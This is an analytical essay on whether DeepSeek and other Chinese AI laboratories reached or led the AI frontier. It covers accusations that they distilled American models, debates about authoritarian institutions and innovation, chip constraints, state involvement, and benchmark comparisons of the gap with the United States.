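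Amodei had reasons to play DeepSeek down. Anthropic competes with it, and his essay's stated purpose was to defend American controls on chip exports, which DeepSeek's success seemed to discredit. Readers also have to take his word for Anthropic's costs and internal tests. But he credited DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations", especially in how it stores keys and values for attention and how far it pushed mixture-of-experts. He also conceded that the first company to demonstrate the expected savings was Chinese, which had never happened before.

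That concession weakens the argument from the cost trend. Costs fall because researchers find ways to cut them, so a laboratory that keeps pace has to discover those methods or adopt them from others. Amodei believed that American companies were making similar savings without copying DeepSeek, but if they were, they had not yet shown it.

### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

Distillation is a more damaging charge, because training on a rival's outputs requires the rival to have built its model first. News reports in January 2025 said OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on their models' outputs. Ball thought there was a strong chance that DeepSeek had trained V3 on OpenAI outputs, since V3 often identified itself as an OpenAI model.

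DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek's researchers had told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the paper, they wrote that V3's main training used only ordinary web pages and e-books, but admitted that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". They denied adding such answers on purpose in the last phase of that training, but V3 may still have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly through those pages.

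V3 could call itself an OpenAI model just as easily from picking up OpenAI answers on the web as from deliberate copying, so Ball's observation doesn't show which happened. Neither kind of copying from older OpenAI models explains R1's reasoning very well. DeepSeek says V3's base model has a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, two months before OpenAI showed o1, so its web data could have included many answers from GPT-4 but none from o1. OpenAI also hid o1's chain of reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected examples of it.

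DeepSeek also explains where it got the few thousand worked examples it used to start R1's training. R1-Zero generated the originals, and the researchers kept those that were readable and ended in a correct answer. Human annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, V3 used those as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results.

All of this is DeepSeek's own account, and outsiders cannot check it because the data is unpublished. Huan Sun, the Ohio State researcher, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall was encouraged by other laboratories' replications but could not be completely sure of it. On this evidence, V3 probably learned something from OpenAI's models, at least by accident, while R1's reasoning ability came mainly from DeepSeek's own training.

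### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs. According to Just Security, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of industrial-scale distillation. It describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it. The agencies believe that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to produce training data for its models, including R1. They call the $5.6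 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring that data, though the figure only ever covered computing.

Most of the advisory's evidence on DeepSeek cannot apply to the original R1, released in January 2025. The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled for R1 and V3. GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available in time. But Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, and GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in the second half of that year. The list also omits o1, which R1 supposedly imitated. It fits the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025 much better. The agencies may know more than they published, but they published little evidence for their claim about the original R1.

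The case is stronger for later Chinese models. The agencies claim, for example, that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026). That evidence comes from Chinese documents, so it does not depend on claims by American companies or officials.

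China's foreign ministry called the September accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance. A Chinese embassy spokesman called them a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In July the commerce ministry had accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models (CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). The American agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to companies that evade access restrictions and break the terms of use.

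Some analysts credit efficiency more than distillation. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group said that Chinese laboratories had found algorithms that make attention calculations about ten times less complex (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). A company can use such algorithms and also distil its rivals' models.

Distillation alone is a poor way to take the lead, because the copied model has to exist first. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not last as American companies get better at blocking the practice (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The more a Chinese laboratory relied on distillation in 2026, the better the label "fast follower" fits it, but its reliance in 2026 does not establish what DeepSeek did in 2024.

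### Two meanings of "frontier"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "frontier", which can mean performing as well as the best models or getting there first. R1's performance was at or very near the frontier of released models in January 2025, since OpenAI had announced o3 but not released it. But OpenAI had got there four months before DeepSeek. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told Gordon that many people, himself included, had been wrong about China's ability to develop "these cutting-edge breakthroughs", while Acemoglu saw no breakthrough yet in the same models. Both can be right, because Ding's remark fits how good the models were and Acemoglu's concerns who invented the methods.

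The two sides also disagree about whether engineering efficiency counts as innovation. Acemoglu sees combining known methods better as an achievement that comes before invention. The economist Keyu Jin similarly distinguishes the "tailor-made problem-solving" of Chinese innovators from the systemwide breakthroughs of American ones. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), by contrast, calls DeepSeek's use of mixture-of-experts and reinforcement learning innovative in itself.

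Acemoglu's distinction is harder to defend in AI than in most industries. More computing power generally produces a more capable model, so a method that halves the computing needed for one level of performance also lets a company with the same budget train a better model. A cheaper way to make an existing solar panel, by contrast, does not by itself produce a better panel. Amodei argues in the same essay that companies spend their savings on smarter models, and that American laboratories would apply any of DeepSeek's techniques they had not already found. DeepSeek used its savings to come close to the leaders with fewer chips, and a laboratory with many more chips could use the same techniques to move ahead.

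## What one company's success says about authoritarian institutions

Daron Acemoglu stood by his theory of institutions after DeepSeek's success. He wrote in the Taipei Times that one firm's success cannot settle whether China out-innovates more open societies, or whether innovation under extractive institutions lasts. He also thought DeepSeek was a poor example of the system he was criticising. By his account, most Chinese AI firms work for the government or depend on its funding, while DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund and may have escaped official attention. He asked whether it would stay creative now that it had that attention.

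### How far one model can move the odds

Acemoglu can concede that the model is good and keep most of his theory, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. It assumes that the three claims in the table are equally likely, and that the chance of a near-frontier Chinese model by early 2025 was 0.1, 0.6 or 0.8, depending on which claim is true.

| Authoritarian states... | Probability before | Chance of a near-frontier model | Product | Probability after |
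|---|---|---|---|---|
| cannot come near the frontier | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 7% |
| can follow but not lead | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.200 | 40% |
| can lead | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 53% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of all three products, 0.5. If authoritarian states cannot come near the frontier, such a model should strictly be impossible, but the table uses 0.1 rather than 0 because test scores may overstate the model's ability or it may rely on heavy copying.

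DeepSeek's success nearly rules out that claim, but it is only weak evidence on whether China can lead or only follow. It moves the odds between those two only from 1:1 to 4:3. Selection weakens the evidence further. People argue about DeepSeek because it succeeded, so the relevant probability is that at least one of China's many laboratories would get this far. That probability is higher than for any single company, which brings the two probabilities, 0.6 and 0.8, closer together.

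### Can the rest of the economy follow?

Other sceptics care less about who builds the best model than about what a country does with it. George Magnus, in *China's innovation paradox* (2025), calls DeepSeek an island of technological excellence. He writes that China's most modern industries made up about 13% of its economy in 2022, while over 80% of the economy was sluggish because of property, debt and weak consumer demand. He compares China with Japan. In 1987 an American academic predicted that Japan would dominate semiconductors, robotics and much else, but it lost much of its share of the world economy even though it kept its world-class companies.

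The comparison with Japan supports Magnus's point about growth, but it is weak evidence about authoritarian rule because Japan was a democracy throughout. It also shows that a country can lead in several technologies while its economy stagnates, so a Chinese laboratory could still reach the frontier first even if Magnus is right about China's economy.

Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, make the broader claim that no industrial revolution has ever begun outside advanced democratic capitalism. They argue that a party-state can gather enough resources to produce a DeepSeek or a Sputnik, but that an industrial revolution takes a long series of inventions that build on one another. That requires independent courts, investors who take risks and, above all, customers. High American wages give firms a reason to pay for automation. In China, state control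 of key resources holds down household income, and capital goes to projects the state chooses.

Guo and Xu's history rests on a handful of cases, and some fit badly. Few people could vote in Britain, for example, when its first factories opened. DeepSeek also fits badly, because its money came from a hedge fund rather than from the party-state's power to mobilise resources. Chinese AI companies also don't depend only on Chinese customers. According to the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models, in the 30 days to 7 October 2026. OpenRouter is only one route to market, and heavy use at low prices may not earn much, so Guo and Xu could still be right about revenue.

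### Lind's "smart authoritarianism"

The political scientist Jennifer Lind rejects the premise that the other three share. *How China achieved innovation without freedom* (Lind, 2025) starts from what Samuel Huntington called the king's dilemma, in which a ruler's tight control stifles the economy but loosening it risks the ruler's hold on power. Lind argues that China's leaders escaped the dilemma by opening parts of the economy and the universities while keeping political control, partly through censorship too subtle to provoke much anger. She calls this smart authoritarianism. She claims only that autocracies can innovate, not that they innovate better than democracies.

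Lind's theory is hard to test in its general form. The government cracked down on technology companies from 2020 and eased off from 2023, and she counts both as parts of the model. If every success counts as loosening and every setback as tightening, no evidence could count against the theory. In her Chatham House essay, *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025), she argues more specifically that the freedom of scientists and businesspeople to travel and join international research networks helped make the model work. DeepSeek's treatment since January 2025 bears directly on that claim.

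### A private company, short of chips

DeepSeek's record up to R1 cannot decide between Acemoglu's theory and Lind's, because under both theories, a private company can do well when officials leave it alone. Liang ran DeepSeek loosely, and Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, thinks it unlikely that the state planned its rise. Someone who agrees with Acemoglu can say that DeepSeek did well because it worked like an inclusive institution inside an extractive country. Lind can answer that a clever regime leaves such companies alone, and that most of DeepSeek's engineers trained at Chinese universities.

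Any lag that remains may not be due to authoritarian institutions, because China is also short of chips. Guo and Xu put the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in November 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It estimates that Grok 3, an American model nine months older, took more than eighty times as many, yet Kimi scored better on Epoch's index. A laboratory in any country would struggle to lead with so much less computing power. Even Acemoglu noted that DeepSeek might need the most powerful chips to go further.

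The export controls were also slow to have an effect. Washington did not restrict the H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train V3, until 2023. Mok expected the gap in computing power to keep widening.

The most advanced chips come from very few places, and even the United States relies on factories in Taiwan, so China's failure to make equally good chips is not clear evidence that its institutions are weak.

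By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, so other democracies did not lead either. Medium 3, released by the French company Mistral in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch's index, below the 139 scored by R1, which came out almost four months earlier. If a failure to lead counts against China's political system, it should also count against France's. Money, chips and an early start probably explain more of the American lead than the country's political system does.

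### After the state took notice

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang Wenfeng attended a symposium held by Premier Li Qiang. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity, says he was there to give his opinion on government policy, alongside officials, academics and the heads of state-owned conglomerates.

Travel limits followed within weeks. NDTV, citing The Information, reported that High-Flyer was holding the passports of key research staff and that the government now had a direct say in who could invest in DeepSeek. The Decoder cautioned that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the state had imposed the limits. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the practice had spread to other private AI firms by May 2026. Employers sometimes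 call it company policy and sometimes government guidance. Either way, it conflicts with the freedom of movement that Lind's essay describes.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing three sources, that Chinese officials had also encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had persistent technical problems when it tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips. It went back to Nvidia for training, kept Huawei's chips for running the model, and delayed the release. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) gives the same account but also relies on the Financial Times, so it is not independent confirmation.

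If the report is right, official pressure delayed DeepSeek, which is the kind of harm we would expect from Acemoglu's theory. But the officials had a reason, because Washington could cut off Nvidia's chips at any moment. Chinese chips have also improved. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0, released in June 2026, entirely on Chinese chips.

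DeepSeek took state money later. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, describes a June round that left Liang in control. In October DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors. State-owned investors supplied about 27% of it, up from 2% in the first round, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarises The Information's reporting. Tencent, a private company, still put in more than any single state investor, but Acemoglu would now find it harder to distinguish DeepSeek from Chinese firms that take government money.

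Despite all this, DeepSeek released two updates to V3 in the second half of 2025, previewed V4 in April 2026 and released V4.1 Flash in September. That partly answers Acemoglu's question about the spotlight, but less than two years is a short test of a theory in which an extractive state can grow fast for decades before it slows.

### From one laboratory to many

By late 2026 the argument no longer depended on one company. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and took it as a sign of growing depth among Chinese developers (CAISI, 2025). Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. It ranked third in the world on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a model-testing company, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Two months later it was ninth, after new releases from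 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026).

Z.ai, which began at Tsinghua, a public university, also reached the top group with its GLM models. It started out much closer to the state than DeepSeek did, which weakens the case that DeepSeek succeeded because of its distance from the state. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models and suggests that no single one may ever beat the American leaders at everything. Different companies might lead in different areas, as ByteDance has come close to doing in video.

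This breadth makes it hard to dismiss DeepSeek as a fluke. But it is weaker evidence than a dozen independent successes would be, because the companies build on one another's published models and papers. If the American accusations about distillation are right, they also build on the same American models.

### Measuring the gap

Some measures compare test scores. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index found the gap had "effectively closed" by March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence based the 3% figure that China Daily repeated in October on LiveBench, a public ranking that uses questions, puzzles and tasks.

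Other measures estimate how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), applies the method to Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, and *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's results on hacking skills.

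| Measure | Chinese models tested | Gap to the leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | Best model, March 2026 | 2.7% of the score |
| LiveBench | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September 2026 | 3% of the score |
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 1.5 months |
| Epoch's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch's index | All leading models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
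| UK hacking tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |

The 3% gap between the top Chinese and American models is real, but it is easy to read too much into it. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) reports scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, which means DeepSeek lost about 14% more points. The percentage gap has to shrink as the best scores on a test approach 100, even if the leaders remain far ahead on harder work. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

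Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro lags depend heavily on the choice of tests. It looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but CAISI, which fixed its own list of tests in advance, put the lag at eight months. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition. V4 Pro scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private set of software tasks, and 46% to 79% on a largely private set of abstract puzzles.

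CAISI also scores all the models on one scale, where each additional 200 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by about three. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so the American model's odds were roughly 13 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

Others found the same pattern as CAISI, which one might suspect of bias because its parent, the Commerce Department, also runs the American chip controls. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 took first place in a ranking of front-end coding based on people's preferences, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath, where some American models came close to 90%. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American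 models averaged 28.5.

A lag of four to eight months is therefore more believable than one of a few weeks. The lag may be shrinking, since the British institute had measured six to ten months through most of 2025.

### Models that the public cannot test

Public rankings compare released models, but American laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. Fable 5, the first generally available Claude model at about the same level, came out on 9 June. For those fifteen weeks, a public ranking would have understated what Anthropic could do.

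Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the rankings mislead only to the extent that American companies wait longer. scaling01 thinks they do, partly because they test more thoroughly for safety, which might add a month to the true gap. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working on GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Kimi K3's fall from third to ninth is consistent with this, since when it came out, its rivals must already have been building at least some of the models that overtook it.

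### Has a Chinese laboratory been first?

Chinese models have ranked first on particular tests, as Kimi K3 did in front-end coding. Chinese researchers may also have been the first to develop forms of attention that need less computing power. Brendan Burke, the analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, said that American laboratories had initially just used more computing power to run the inefficient version. The Chinese work would then be original, and a shortage of chips seems to have prompted it. But no Chinese laboratory is known to have been first with a new capability as important as the reasoning that OpenAI showed with o1.

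Prominent Chinese experts have said much the same in China Daily, a state newspaper where they had little reason to play China down. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, said the country still lags in original innovation. Tang Jie of Tsinghua University said it needs more breakthroughs that begin in China.

The earlier calculation can be extended to include this absence, again with invented numbers. Suppose the chance that a Chinese laboratory would, by late 2026, have made an advance on o1's scale before anyone else was 30% if authoritarian states can lead, 5% if they can only follow (through luck), and zero if they cannot come near the frontier. Since no such advance has appeared, the probability that they can lead falls from 53% to 46%, the same as the probability that they can only follow. Had one appeared, the probability that they can lead would have risen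 to 89%. If the shortage of chips would have held back even a country with ideal institutions, 30% is too high and the absence is even weaker evidence.
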